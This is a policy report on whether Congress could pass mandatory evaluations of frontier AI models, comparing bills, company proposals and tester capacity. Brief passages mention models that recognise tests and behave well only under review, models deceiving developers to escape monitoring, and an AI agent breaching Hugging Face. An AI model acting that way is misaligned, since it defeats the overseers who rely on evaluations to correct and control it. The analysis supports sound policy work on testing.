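# The political feasibility of mandatory evaluations of advanced AI systems

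## What mandatory evaluations are, and what political feasibility means

A mandatory evaluation of an advanced AI system is a structured test that a law or binding order requires the developer to run or undergo, with a penalty for noncompliance. Proposals for such tests cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Legislators usually identify these by the computing power used to train them, the developer's revenue, or both. Supporters want the models tested before release and again while people are using them. In the United States, where most of the developers are based, Congress had several competing bills before it at the end of November 2026 but had passed none.

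Whether a legislature can pass a law requiring evaluations depends a good deal on what "evaluation" and "mandatory" mean in the text, since a company may tolerate one version and fight another.

### What testers do

Testers often use a "capture the flag" challenge to find out whether a model could help someone attack a computer network. They hide a piece of text, the flag, in a target computer system, and give the model software tools and a program that helps it recover from errors. The model must find its own way in and retrieve the flag, and a script can score the result automatically. Harder versions need a long chain of steps.

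The British government's AI Security Institute uses this format extensively, according to *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of roughly its first year of work. It also gives models large sets of questions and has another model grade the answers against rubrics written by human experts. In red teaming, specialists spend hours trying to get dangerous help out of a model. The most laborious method is the uplift study, in which researchers compare how well people do a task with the model and with ordinary tools such as internet search.

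The methods differ a lot in how long they take, which matters once a statute sets a deadline. The institute expected a light automated round to take one to two weeks, including checks and a report. A standard round with manual probing would take one to two weeks of testing, and the deepest kind several weeks. The institute planned to move to a heavier round only when a lighter one found something worrying. A model that needed all three rounds could easily take longer to evaluate than the 30 days that one of the bills now before Congress sets as its basic review period.

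A model's failure to find the flag is also hard to interpret. The model may lack the skill, or the testers may not have found the prompts and tools that would bring it out. The institute found that performance varied greatly across areas of cyber work, so a poor result in one area is little guide to the others. It thought the science was too young for an outside evaluation to certify a model as safe. Testing methods have advanced since then, but no test that can reveal a dangerous capability can also prove that a model has none. A law that makes release conditional on passing the tests therefore relies on them much more than a law that only requires somebody to run them and report the results.

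The evaluator can be the developer, a private third party or a government body. The developer knows the model best but has the most to lose from a bad result. A third party is more independent, though one commenter told the US Commerce Department that market incentives alone would probably favour lax audits. A government body can draw on secret information about weapons and attackers. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

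### A duty to test and a power to block

The federal arrangement in place in late 2026 is voluntary. In an executive order on June 2, President Trump told agencies to set up a framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance, so a developer that declines to take part breaks no rule, whereas it would face a penalty under a mandatory scheme.

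Timing is a separate choice. A pre-deployment evaluation takes place before release, when the developer can still fix or withhold the model. An ongoing evaluation is repeated after release, because the model's abilities can change. The AI Security Institute's reasons to retest include a major update, a new tool such as web search, and outsiders discovering a better way to draw out the model's capabilities or get around its safeguards. A law that covers only the first release would not require retesting in any of these cases.

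The most politically important distinction is between a duty to test and approval power. Under a duty to test alone, a developer may not skip the evaluation or hide the result, but may release the model whatever the testers find. Approval power lets an official block the release because of those findings. Many proposals fall between the two. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated a draft bill that requires tests and regular review by registered outside evaluators. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could act against a dangerous model under that draft, and only by asking a federal judge to halt it. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act goes further by generally making release depend on the developer carrying out recommendations from the National Security Agency. But its release-by-default clause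 lets the developer go ahead if the government misses its deadline, so an understaffed reviewer would lose its power to block a release by running late.

### From a 2023 white paper to bills in Congress

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) proposed much of this design. It argued that a small class of models needed its own rules because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse of a model once it is in wide use, and those abilities may spread quickly to others. It recommended that developers assess risks before deployment, using tests for dangerous capabilities, and let outside experts examine the model. Whether and how the model is released should depend on the results, and developers should repeat the assessment when significant new information emerges.

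The 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as academics and think-tank researchers, though the paper notes that they do not all necessarily agree with every claim. They thought self-regulation was a useful first step but probably insufficient. For enforcement, they considered a supervisory authority that could impose sanctions, and licences for deploying frontier models and perhaps for developing them. They defined a frontier model as a highly capable general model that could have dangerous abilities. They acknowledged that this definition was too imprecise to put in a regulation, and offered a threshold of training compute as a starting point.

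The following year, the US government considered whether to make evaluations mandatory. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024), part of a report by the Commerce Department's telecommunications and information agency, supported requiring independent evaluations "where warranted", as a check on false claims and risky AI. Critics told the agency that auditors had no accepted standards to apply and that the cost would fall hardest on small firms. The US Chamber of Commerce estimated that an audit would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, which others said was modest compared with the cost of development. The cost objection looks weak for frontier developers that follow the leaders, and weaker still for the largest labs, but the objection about standards has held up better. OpenAI's position then was that voluntary commitments should suffice for pre-deployment testing.

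By autumn 2026, federal lawmakers had taken up the demand. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on September 14 that Senate negotiators wanted a legal duty of care for AI firms and a federal power to block unsafe models, in a draft that would also override state AI laws. On October 7, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework with a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Gottheimer introduced his bill on November 10 with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. The law firm Crowell & Moring's review, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), finds that members of both parties support mandatory rules for frontier AI, but that divided government leaves the scope and timing of any law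 uncertain.

### What political feasibility means

The political feasibility of a proposal is the likelihood that a body with the authority to adopt it will adopt and keep it, given the people and institutions involved and the time they have.

Policy analysts began to study political feasibility around 1970. Dror (1969), in *The Prediction of Political Feasibility*, linked an actor's ability to influence policy, the probability attached to each policy option, and the range of options open at a particular time. Meltsner (1972) published *Political feasibility and policy analysis* in *Public Administration Review*. By then "politically infeasible" was a common verdict, and Majone (1975), in *On the notion of political feasibility*, complained that people used the term too loosely for it to be much use in analysis. They confused it with political cost, or with whether the timing was right. He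 argued that anyone who calls a proposal infeasible should have to name the constraint that blocks it, such as a shortage of political resources, a limit on how a policy may distribute its benefits and costs, or an institutional rule.

A claim that mandatory evaluations are politically infeasible is more useful if it names a specific obstacle. Someone can check whether "the sponsors lack the votes to override a presidential veto," whereas "Congress will never require AI testing" only expresses pessimism.

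Political feasibility is a separate question from technical feasibility, legality and desirability. Technical feasibility concerns whether adequate tests exist and whether enough people can run them. Legality concerns whether the body adopting the rule has the power to do so, and whether the rule respects constitutional limits. Desirability concerns whether the rule would do more good than harm. The answers affect one another, since a senator who thinks the tests are worthless is less likely to vote to require them. But a legislature can pass a rule that nobody can carry out or that a court later strikes down, and it can leave an excellent rule in committee for years.

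Philosophers have tried to say more exactly what "feasible" means. In 2012 Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, proposed two tests, one categorical and one comparative. The categorical test asks whether any hard constraint, something that nobody can breach, rules the outcome out. The comparative test asks how probable the outcome is, given the soft constraints, if the agent in question tries to bring it about. Soft constraints make success less likely without excluding it. Lawford-Smith, in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, counts economic conditions, entrenched institutions and culture among them, and writes the second idea as a formula:

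SF(O) = P(O | max A)

Here SF(O) is the degree to which outcome O is feasible, and max A is the action, among those open to the agent, that gives O its best chance. She thinks the categorical test is rarely useful in politics because very few serious proposals are strictly impossible. This seems right for AI testing, which no law of nature forbids. Some hard constraints do apply temporarily, though. She gives the absolute limit of an available workforce as an example, and a statute that required hundreds of specialists with security clearances next month would hit that limit.

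Her account doesn't count the agent's own reluctance as a constraint. If Gottheimer is the agent, other members' unwillingness is a soft constraint on him, but his own possible loss of interest is not. Feasibility therefore depends on who the agent is. A testing law is highly feasible for Congress as a whole, which mostly needs to try, but much less feasible for a single member of the House. Southwood, in *The feasibility issue*, objects that all such accounts presuppose an agent, when the open question in politics is often whether a scattered set of people can be brought to act together at all. A coalition that doesn't exist yet is in that position. Hamlin (2017), in *Feasibility Four Ways*, makes the related complaint that explaining feasibility through "constraints" and "trying" leaves the hard part of the problem in what those two words mean.

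Southwood also warns against treating a forecast as a judgment about feasibility. Australia, for example, will almost certainly not invade Tuvalu, although it easily could. Similarly, the chance that a testing law passes is different from the chance that it passes if people with real influence make it a priority. The definition at the start of this discussion concerns the first chance, which may be low because the obstacles are high or only because nobody influential has tried.

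Both numbers depend on the time allowed. Southwood notes that closing a detention centre may be more feasible for a government this year than this week. A testing bill likewise has better odds over the two years of the next Congress than in the few weeks left of the present one. More time also lets people change the constraints. A voluntary programme could train the staff that a mandatory one would need, but it could also persuade legislators that they need do nothing more.

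The philosopher David Wiens argues that two outcomes may each be achievable alone but not together, because they draw on the same limited resources. Silva (2019) resists this argument in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, preferring to judge outcomes one at a time and consider combinations afterwards. With legislation, it is hard to leave combinations until later, because a strict testing law may be achievable, and so may a law that the president will sign, even if no law can be both.

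### How a rule gets adopted

A venue is a body with the authority to adopt a rule, such as a legislature, an agency, a state or the European Union. People fight over venues because whoever controls one controls the text of the rule. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Semafor report that some incoming Democratic committee leaders in the House have been lobbying against a special AI panel to protect their own jurisdictions. A veto point is a stage at which one actor or group can stop a proposal, such as a committee whose chair can refuse to schedule a vote.

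Members of Congress who fully agree about testing can still disagree about preemption, which is when federal law overrides state law. A federal "floor" leaves stricter state laws in force, while a "ceiling" overrides them. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on oversight of frontier models, would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on matters such as third-party audits. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) reports that one of the bill's two sponsors has since outlined a version that sets a floor. Lieu, a California Democrat about to join his party's House leadership, says he would reject a ceiling.

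A proposal first has to reach the agenda, and often an event puts it there. Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced a bill on emergency shutdown powers two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Then somebody has to draft the proposal, and the draft can have flaws that don't show up in vote counts. Lieu's bill covers incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", so it may not cover the breach that prompted it, which began inside a test.

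Once the sponsors have a text, they look for a coalition, and they usually have to accept amendments to get one. Having a sponsor from each party, as Gottheimer's bill does, is a start. The coalition then has to get the text past every veto point in its venue, and an opponent can stop it at any one of them. Gottheimer's bill has gone to two House committees, Energy and Commerce and Intelligence, and still has to get through the rest of Congress and the president. After a rule is enacted, the dispute moves to the courts, where a developer can argue that the rule exceeds the government's powers. If a judge agrees, the sponsors have to redraft it or look for another venue.

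## How the terms of a testing requirement affect who will accept it

The sponsors of a testing bill can gain or lose support by changing a few terms, such as the size of the developers it covers, the agency that runs the tests, and what happens if that agency is late. Most of these changes gain some support and lose some, because a term that reassures developers tends to disappoint the law's original supporters.

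Federal proposals still differ widely on who should test models and who can suspend them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, uses private inspectors licensed by the Commerce Department and lets the Commerce Secretary suspend a model in an emergency. Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico revealed in mid-October, also uses private inspectors but leaves any suspension to a judge. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act sends models to the National Security Agency (NSA). The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced in September 2025, assigns testing to the Energy Department. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law assigns it to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. The table includes Senator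 Mark Warner's AI Risk Management and Security Act only for its notice requirement.

| Proposal | Who examines the model | When | What can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The developer and, for the very largest developers, licensed private verifiers | Developer publishes its results by the day of release; verifiers report at least every six months | An emergency order from the Commerce Secretary |
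| American AI Security Act | NSA | Before release, for 30 days and possibly 30 more | Failure to carry out NSA recommendations, unless the government misses its deadline |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act | – | Access 45 days before release | – |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | Before release | Failure to take part or to hand over requested material |
| OpenAI's proposal | CAISI | Before release, by a deadline set in law | No power to block |
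| Anthropic's draft bill | The developer and registered private evaluators | Periodically | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

### Which developers the law covers

Drafters usually start with a threshold for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The FRONTIER Act sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, and so does the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Anthropic's June framework, the basis for its draft bill, sets it at a tenth of that. But Quartz (2026) reports that the framework covers only developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. Any of these thresholds would exempt universities and most start-ups, so opponents of the law would lose their most sympathetic witnesses.

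The FRONTIER Act adds two tiers above its compute line. A developer is "large" if it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. It must publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows that framework. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period, must also retain a licensed verifier. Other developers above the compute line mainly have to publish a report with each new model and tell the government about serious incidents.

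The House's FRONTIER Act places a developer in its large tier only if it meets both a revenue test and a spending test, whereas Anthropic's framework requires only one of the two. A well-funded lab that spends $4 billion over three years on a model it has not begun to sell would have almost no revenue, so it would fall outside the Act's large tier however dangerous its model was. Under Anthropic's framework, its spending alone would be enough to include it. Investors in young labs would presumably prefer the House bill, and anyone worried about a dangerous model from an unfamiliar company should prefer Anthropic's framework.

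In its blueprint, OpenAI also promises to spare small firms, but it gives no threshold. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a provision-by-provision critique for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, points out that audits and evaluations still impose a cost on start-ups trying to enter the frontier tier. Whether the rule protects newcomers or incumbents therefore depends on where the threshold is set and who pays for the tests.

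Drafters also have to decide who may later change which models the law covers. The FRONTIER Act lets a Commerce official raise its thresholds but not lower them. This reassures developers below the thresholds that the official cannot extend the law to them, but it also means the official cannot extend it to a dangerous model that better methods have allowed someone to train with less computation. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Energy Secretary may propose a new definition, but it takes effect only if Congress approves it by joint resolution. This keeps lawmakers in control, but even technical corrections must go back through Congress.

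### Which dangers the tests look for

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has the longest list of risks to test for. It includes attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI systems, and the erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. Testers would also have to judge whether AI could reach superintelligence and recommend ways of managing it, "including potential nationalization", as Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) reports. The list covers concerns of unions and civil-liberties groups, but it also makes the bill easy to attack. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued that the bill would divert time and money from keeping America ahead in AI.

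A shorter list of risks to test for gives testers less work and frightens fewer legislators. Under the FRONTIER Act, a risk is catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of a few listed ways, such as helping somebody make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The single-incident rule leaves out harm that builds up gradually, such as job losses. According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer's reviews would concentrate on serious cyber threats and on help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. That focus suits members of Congress whose interest in AI comes from national security.

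A testing requirement limited to a short list of harms can also lose support because of the harms it omits. Khan notes that OpenAI's definition of safety leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and labour displacement, the harms that prompted most existing AI regulation. A legislator whose constituents worry about their jobs has little reason to spend effort on such a bill unless it is combined with other measures.

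Even a short list may include risks that cannot be tested for. OpenAI's covers cyber and weapons risks, loss of control, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. Khan observes that there is no accepted way to measure the last two. Anthropic's framework likewise names AI-accelerated AI development as one of four catastrophic risks. But the draft bill would allow a model to be halted only over biological weapons, cyberattacks or the model evading its developer's controls, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters report. Leaving out self-improvement makes the power to halt a model easier to defend in court, but it will disappoint those who regard self-improvement as the main danger.

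### Who does the testing

Government testers have secret information and don't depend on developers for fees, but a developer has to trust them with its most valuable property. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let the Energy Department ask for code, training data and model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model. Gottheimer's choice of the NSA partly addresses this worry because the agency is used to guarding secrets, but civil-liberties groups may object to an intelligence agency inspecting software that the public uses every day.

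Private testers are easier for industry to accept, but they raise the problem of who pays them. Under Anthropic's draft, developers would pay their own evaluators, provided the fee did not depend on the result. Developers could not pay for a favourable result, but evaluators would still have a reason to please them in the hope of being hired again. The FRONTIER Act addresses this through licensing. A verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry, and the Commerce Department must revoke its licence if models it has verified fall short of the required safety, unless the verifier had reported the failing and recommended an adequate remedy, and the developer was at fault for not acting. This gives verifiers a reason to report problems in writing. Their reports would also go to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften them first.

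In return, the bill protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only if a verifier caused death or serious injury by wilful misconduct, and they would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without this kind of protection, few firms might apply, since one missed danger could bankrupt them. But victims and their lawyers would have a serious grievance, and Democrats close to trial lawyers may raise it. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) is stricter on developers, saying that compliance with a federal regime should not by itself give them immunity under state law.

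Khan questions whether private testers are needed. The US government already lets accredited private firms assess the security of cloud services through its FedRAMP programme, because there are too many services for officials to examine, but there are only about five frontier developers. She argues that government testers might be quicker to set up for so few companies and easier to keep independent, although she allows that a mix of government and private testers could make sense as the number of models grows. Her argument is persuasive for testing before release, but weaker for the continuous inspection of company safeguards in the FRONTIER Act, which could require far more people than testing each new model.

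### Who may stop a release

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill forbids anyone to deploy an advanced system without taking part in the testing programme and providing material on request. The text at congress.wiki sets a fine of at least $1 million for each day of a violation. As worded, the ban punishes a refusal to cooperate rather than a bad test result. But a department can hold up a release for months by repeatedly asking for more material, without formally refusing the release. Dean Ball, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". Some safety advocates liked it for much the same reason. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk from AI, found only a handful of small faults in the bill.

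OpenAI's proposal, by contrast, would let the developer decide whether to release a model. CAISI would examine the model and recommend precautions, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. Khan describes this as close to advisory, a well-funded government test team attached to a disclosure rule. She sees real value in not putting one government censor between a company and the public, but objects that neither publicity nor a later lawsuit can undo a catastrophe. OpenAI says developers should remain liable for severe harms without blanket protection, but does not say what standard of care they must meet or who may sue.

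The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both let developers release models without permission but allow restrictions in an emergency. They use nearly the same threshold of $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously hurt, but differ in who has to act first.

The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Secretary issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment that the risk is imminent, and in an extreme case without warning the developer. The order lasts up to 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, which the department must hold and decide within 30 days. The department has to justify its order at the hearing. A final order needs a written finding, lasts 90 days, and can be renewed only on a new finding. Courts cannot review the provisional order until a final one follows, except on constitutional grounds. A company that disobeys faces penalties of up to $10 million a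 day, and a person who does so wilfully faces up to ten years in prison.

Under Anthropic's draft, a disputed model would stay in use while the department made its case to the judge, whereas under the House bill it would stay out of use while the company made its case. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and it is surely weaker on the emergency power. Requiring a judge's approval should make that power more acceptable to people who distrust the administration in office, including some Democrats. But it would work poorly against a model that is already attacking computers, unless the judge can act within hours.

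Both texts also stop the rest of the government from suspending a model. The FRONTIER Act makes its emergency order the only way any federal official, "including the President", may restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. CNA reports that Washington forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. A developer that has been through this could reasonably prefer a statute with a defined blocking power, a hearing and an expiry date over the powers officials already have. But the White House would give up discretion, so the President may be less willing to sign.

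### Testing again after release

Retesting covers changes a developer makes after release, but requiring it after every change could overwhelm the testers. Gottheimer's bill requires a new review before a developer deploys a model with "substantial modifications". OpenAI asks for clear thresholds for which later versions need retesting, and separately for periodic outside assessments. The FRONTIER Act defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys the model, such as a new feature or the release of its weights, that makes a new risk assessment necessary. This definition is rather circular, since somebody has to know that an assessment is necessary to know that the change is substantial. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write proper criteria.

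Companies will lobby hard over which model updates require a new evaluation. If the rule covers small updates, a developer that improves its product every week could spend much of the year under review. But a developer can avoid a rule that covers only big updates by splitting a big change into several small ones.

The House bill relies less on the definition than Gottheimer's does, because its verifiers report at least every six months whether or not anything has changed. If a verifier learns that one of its earlier conclusions no longer holds, it must report this within seven days. The developer then has seven days to say what it will do, and the verifier has another seven to judge whether that is enough. Commerce may also order an extra assessment at any time. The verifiers must consider models that the developer uses only internally. Some dangers could appear during internal use, before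 there is a release to review.

This arrangement appeals to developers because it doesn't delay launches, but the first outside evaluation of a new model may come months after its public release. Later testing achieves less if the developer has published the weights, because an emergency order can bind the developer and people who knowingly act with it but can't retrieve copies from computers around the world. Khan makes a related point about incident reports in OpenAI's plan, since a developer can't observe what happens to weights it has given away. Open-weight developers may welcome this gap, while their closed competitors have reason to complain about it.

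### The waiting period and the missed deadline

Developers that must wait for a review want a short one. Gottheimer's bill allows 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and Warner's calls for access 45 days before release. OpenAI wants a fixed limit but leaves the number to Congress. The longer the wait, the more a developer loses to rivals, particularly foreign ones that the law may not cover. But if the wait is too short, testers can run only the quick automated checks.

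A testing requirement that gives the government a deadline must also say what happens if the government misses it. Gottheimer and OpenAI would both let the developer release the model by default. OpenAI's wording would let a developer deploy without penalty if CAISI ran late for lack of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints". Default release protects developers from an agency that blocks models through delay, and it probably wins over legislators who would never vote for an open-ended review. But it also lets anyone who controls the agency's budget weaken the law by underfunding the agency, without having to repeal it.

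Some arithmetic shows how many testers the law would need. Suppose that each of the roughly five frontier developers had one covered model ready at the start of September 2026, and that one team needs 30 days to examine one model. The government would need five teams, all of them free on the first day of the month. More generally, if releases keep coming at a steady rate,

teams needed = models submitted per month × months needed per review

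so five models a month and one month per review again give five teams. If each developer also makes one substantial modification a month, the number is ten. If a team can finish in 15 days, it falls back to five.

Now suppose there are only two teams, that five models arrive at the start of every month, and that the agency always uses the 30-day extension in Gottheimer's bill. The teams examine two of the September models in September and two more in October. The fifth has then waited 60 days, and its developer may release it. By then the October models have already waited a month, so the teams finish only two of them in November before the other three are released unexamined. The same thing happens to each later batch. The extension lets the teams examine two more models from the first batch but no more from later ones, because it adds waiting time without adding testers.

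With two teams, the review covers 40 per cent of the models. It still has some value, since a sensible agency would start with the most worrying ones. But a developer could anticipate this and submit its model when the queue was longest. With no teams, the developer would only have to hand over access and wait for the deadline to pass.

Removing the default does not solve the problem. With the same two teams and five new models a month, a law that made every developer wait for a finished review would leave 36 reviews unfinished after a year. Few members of Congress would defend that, and the pressure to suspend the law would be hard to resist. As a compromise, Khan proposes giving the agency either a limited extension, so that it does not automatically lose its chance to review a model, or funding that matches its workload. The calculation suggests that funding matters much more, because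 extra time helps only with a temporary rush.

### Whether the testers and the science are ready

Opponents can accept all of these terms and still object that nobody is ready to carry them out. Staffing is partly a question of money. Khan reads the discussion draft that led to the FRONTIER Act as implying about $100 million a year for CAISI. With that budget, she thinks specialists and secure computers for classified material would be harder to afford than computing power, because testing a model takes far less computing power than training one. Industry can pay specialists more, and special hiring rules like those OpenAI proposes would speed up recruitment but not close the pay gap.

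OpenAI also wants CAISI to do several difficult things at once, including testing models, certifying private assessors and working out how to measure recursive self-improvement. Khan argues that new agencies commonly fall short by trying to build several capabilities at the same time. Many of the people CAISI needs would come from the companies it tests, and she finds no safeguards in the blueprint against the resulting conflicts of interest.

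Congress is now considering the duty to test partly separately from the body that would do the testing. The June discussion draft had a subtitle on CAISI, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office. *Congress moves at tech pace* recounts that the sponsors then introduced the frontier-oversight core of that 269-page text as its own bill. That bill has no provision on CAISI and no funding for the new Commerce office, apart from fees that cover only the cost of registering large developers. A separate bill, H.R. 9363, would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to the text of a substitute from the House Science Committee (2026). Narrow bills are often easier to pass, but Congress could now enact the duty to test and put off legislation on the body that would do the testing.

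The scientific objection is harder to answer with money. Testers struggle to bring out everything a model can do, and they have to assume that they have thought of the ways it could do harm and that their tests resemble those harms closely enough. They also have to assume that the model behaves the same way in testing as it will in use. A model that can recognise a test might refuse a dangerous request during the review and comply with it later, and repeating the same kind of test would not expose the difference.

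The Hawley-Blumenthal programme must estimate the likelihood of "scheming behavior" along with other incidents. The FRONTIER Act requires developers to report when a model deceives them to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it. This exclusion protects honest testing because developers that look hard for deception do not have to report each case they provoke as an emergency. The reporting duty gives officials evidence beyond the test results, but only if the developer notices the deception.

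The FRONTIER Act also requires verifiers to decide whether a developer's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. Today's tests can hardly support that judgment. On a simple reading, if a model will bring $20 billion in benefits and might cause a $1 trillion disaster, it passes when the chance of disaster is 1 per cent, an expected loss of $10 billion, but fails when the chance is 3 per cent, an expected loss of $30 billion. Verifiers would have to tell those two probabilities apart, and a test showing that a model can find security flaws in software does not come close to providing such an estimate.

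Weak tests do the most damage to a law that stops releases, because it can block a safe system as well as miss a dangerous one. The high thresholds in the two emergency powers make false alarms less likely, but they require the government to prove an imminent catastrophe with the same uncertain science. An actual incident will often be better evidence for using those powers than a test score.

Supporters of mandatory testing reply that a mandate creates the capacity to test. Few people will start a testing firm without assured customers, and few legislators will fund government testers who have no required tests to carry out. A mandate also gives testers access to models, which helps them improve their methods. The FRONTIER Act follows this logic. It guarantees work for licensed verifiers, shields them from most lawsuits, and has the Government Accountability Office report every year on whether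 there are enough of them. Without a mandate, companies have little reason to open their models to outsiders, so waiting for the science of testing to mature first could mean waiting indefinitely.

The House bill also tries to delay the duty until verifiers are available. The largest developers need not retain a verifier until a year after Commerce first licenses one that can take on a client. The department has 180 days to write the licensing rules, and a verifier may take up to six months to produce its first report. That report might therefore arrive two years after enactment, even if Commerce issued a licence on the day its rules came out. OpenAI would likewise begin mandatory evaluations only "once CAISI has sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity". But it does not say who decides when that is, and an administration that disliked the requirement could deny the agency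 resources and then declare it unready.

The counterargument is that an underfunded mandate discredits itself. If models are routinely released because a deadline has passed, the public may wrongly believe that the government has checked them, and the first disaster will look like a failure of testing rather than of funding. Opponents could then cite the programme's record as grounds for repeal. Unsettled definitions can stall a law too, as staff shortages can. Khan cites a 2022 statute on reporting cyber incidents, which four years later still had no settled definition of the incidents that companies must report.

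The danger is greater if the bill overrides state laws at once and starts federal testing later. Khan warns of this gap in OpenAI's plan, and the FRONTIER Act as introduced has a similar problem. Its restriction on state rules has no delay, but large developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish a safety framework and commission a first audit. Some other duties would apply sooner, including the report due with each new model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the restriction is aimed at frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Supporters of those laws would be giving up rules that already work in exchange for testers who don't exist yet.

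## What AI companies and organised groups want, and how they press for it

A testing law puts its costs on a few companies and spreads its benefits over the whole population. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups have the advantage in such contests. Suppose a testing law costs five developers $50 million each and lowers the expected losses of 130 million households by $10 each. Together the households gain $1.3 billion, about five times what the developers lose. But a developer with $50 million at stake can sensibly hire lobbyists, while hardly anyone will spend an evening writing to a senator over $10, especially as they get the $10 anyway if other people write.

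The political scientist James Q. Wilson built on this in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). He sorted policies by who bears the burden and who benefits, in each case either a small group or the wider public.

| | A small group pays | The public pays |
|---|---|---|
| A small group gains | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight | Client politics: the beneficiaries press their case with little opposition |
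| The public gains | Entrepreneurial politics: somebody has to mobilise people who are not organised | Majoritarian politics: parties and general opinion decide |

The groups that support and oppose mandatory testing do not fit the pattern of either entrepreneurial politics or client politics very well. Testing looks like entrepreneurial politics because a handful of developers pay for it and everybody is a little safer. Critics of the leading labs think it is client politics, in which those labs gain protection from competitors and their customers pay for it.

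### Who would pay and who would gain

A testing law would burden the largest developers less than it seems, because they already do much of what it would require. The blogger Zvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the major labs test their models before release and also use outside testers. A law requiring this would add some paperwork for them and make less careful rivals do the same testing. Delays and blocked releases would be a far greater burden on the labs.

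Smaller developers worry about fixed costs. If testing costs $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1 per cent of it on testing, and a company with $500 million spends 4 per cent. A revenue threshold of $500 million would exempt start-ups, so companies just above it would bear the heaviest burden relative to their revenue. Developers that publish their models' weights also worry because they cannot recall the weights after a bad test result.

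Investors with stakes in many young companies share these concerns, and must also consider companies that do not exist yet. Chip makers such as Nvidia would lose sales only if testing slowed training. They have more to fear from the measures that could accompany a testing law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to pass three bills on chips along with his safety rules, and he favours keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Chip makers that would otherwise stay out of the debate could oppose a bill that combined all these measures.

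Mandatory evaluations would create customers for private evaluators, making them a small group of supporters with a lot at stake. Safety groups want the law for its own sake, but many will be disappointed if it gives nobody the power to stop a release. Unions and civil-rights groups have the least reason to support it, as most current bills leave out job losses and discrimination.

### What the developers say they want

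OpenAI, which in 2024 thought voluntary commitments should suffice, now asks for a law. Its June blueprint proposes evaluations by CAISI and yearly independent audits, and would have Congress override state laws on the same risks once a comprehensive federal framework is in place. A less noticed proposal would require federal agencies to keep frontier systems off government devices unless the systems had undergone a recognised safety evaluation. That would give developers a commercial reason to seek evaluation even without a general mandate.

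By September OpenAI was more insistent. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national rules before Congress adjourned and promised to support serious bills even if OpenAI would have designed them differently. He wanted the rules to cover only a handful of well-resourced laboratories and not to be used to restrict open-weight models. He also endorsed four California bills and acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them.

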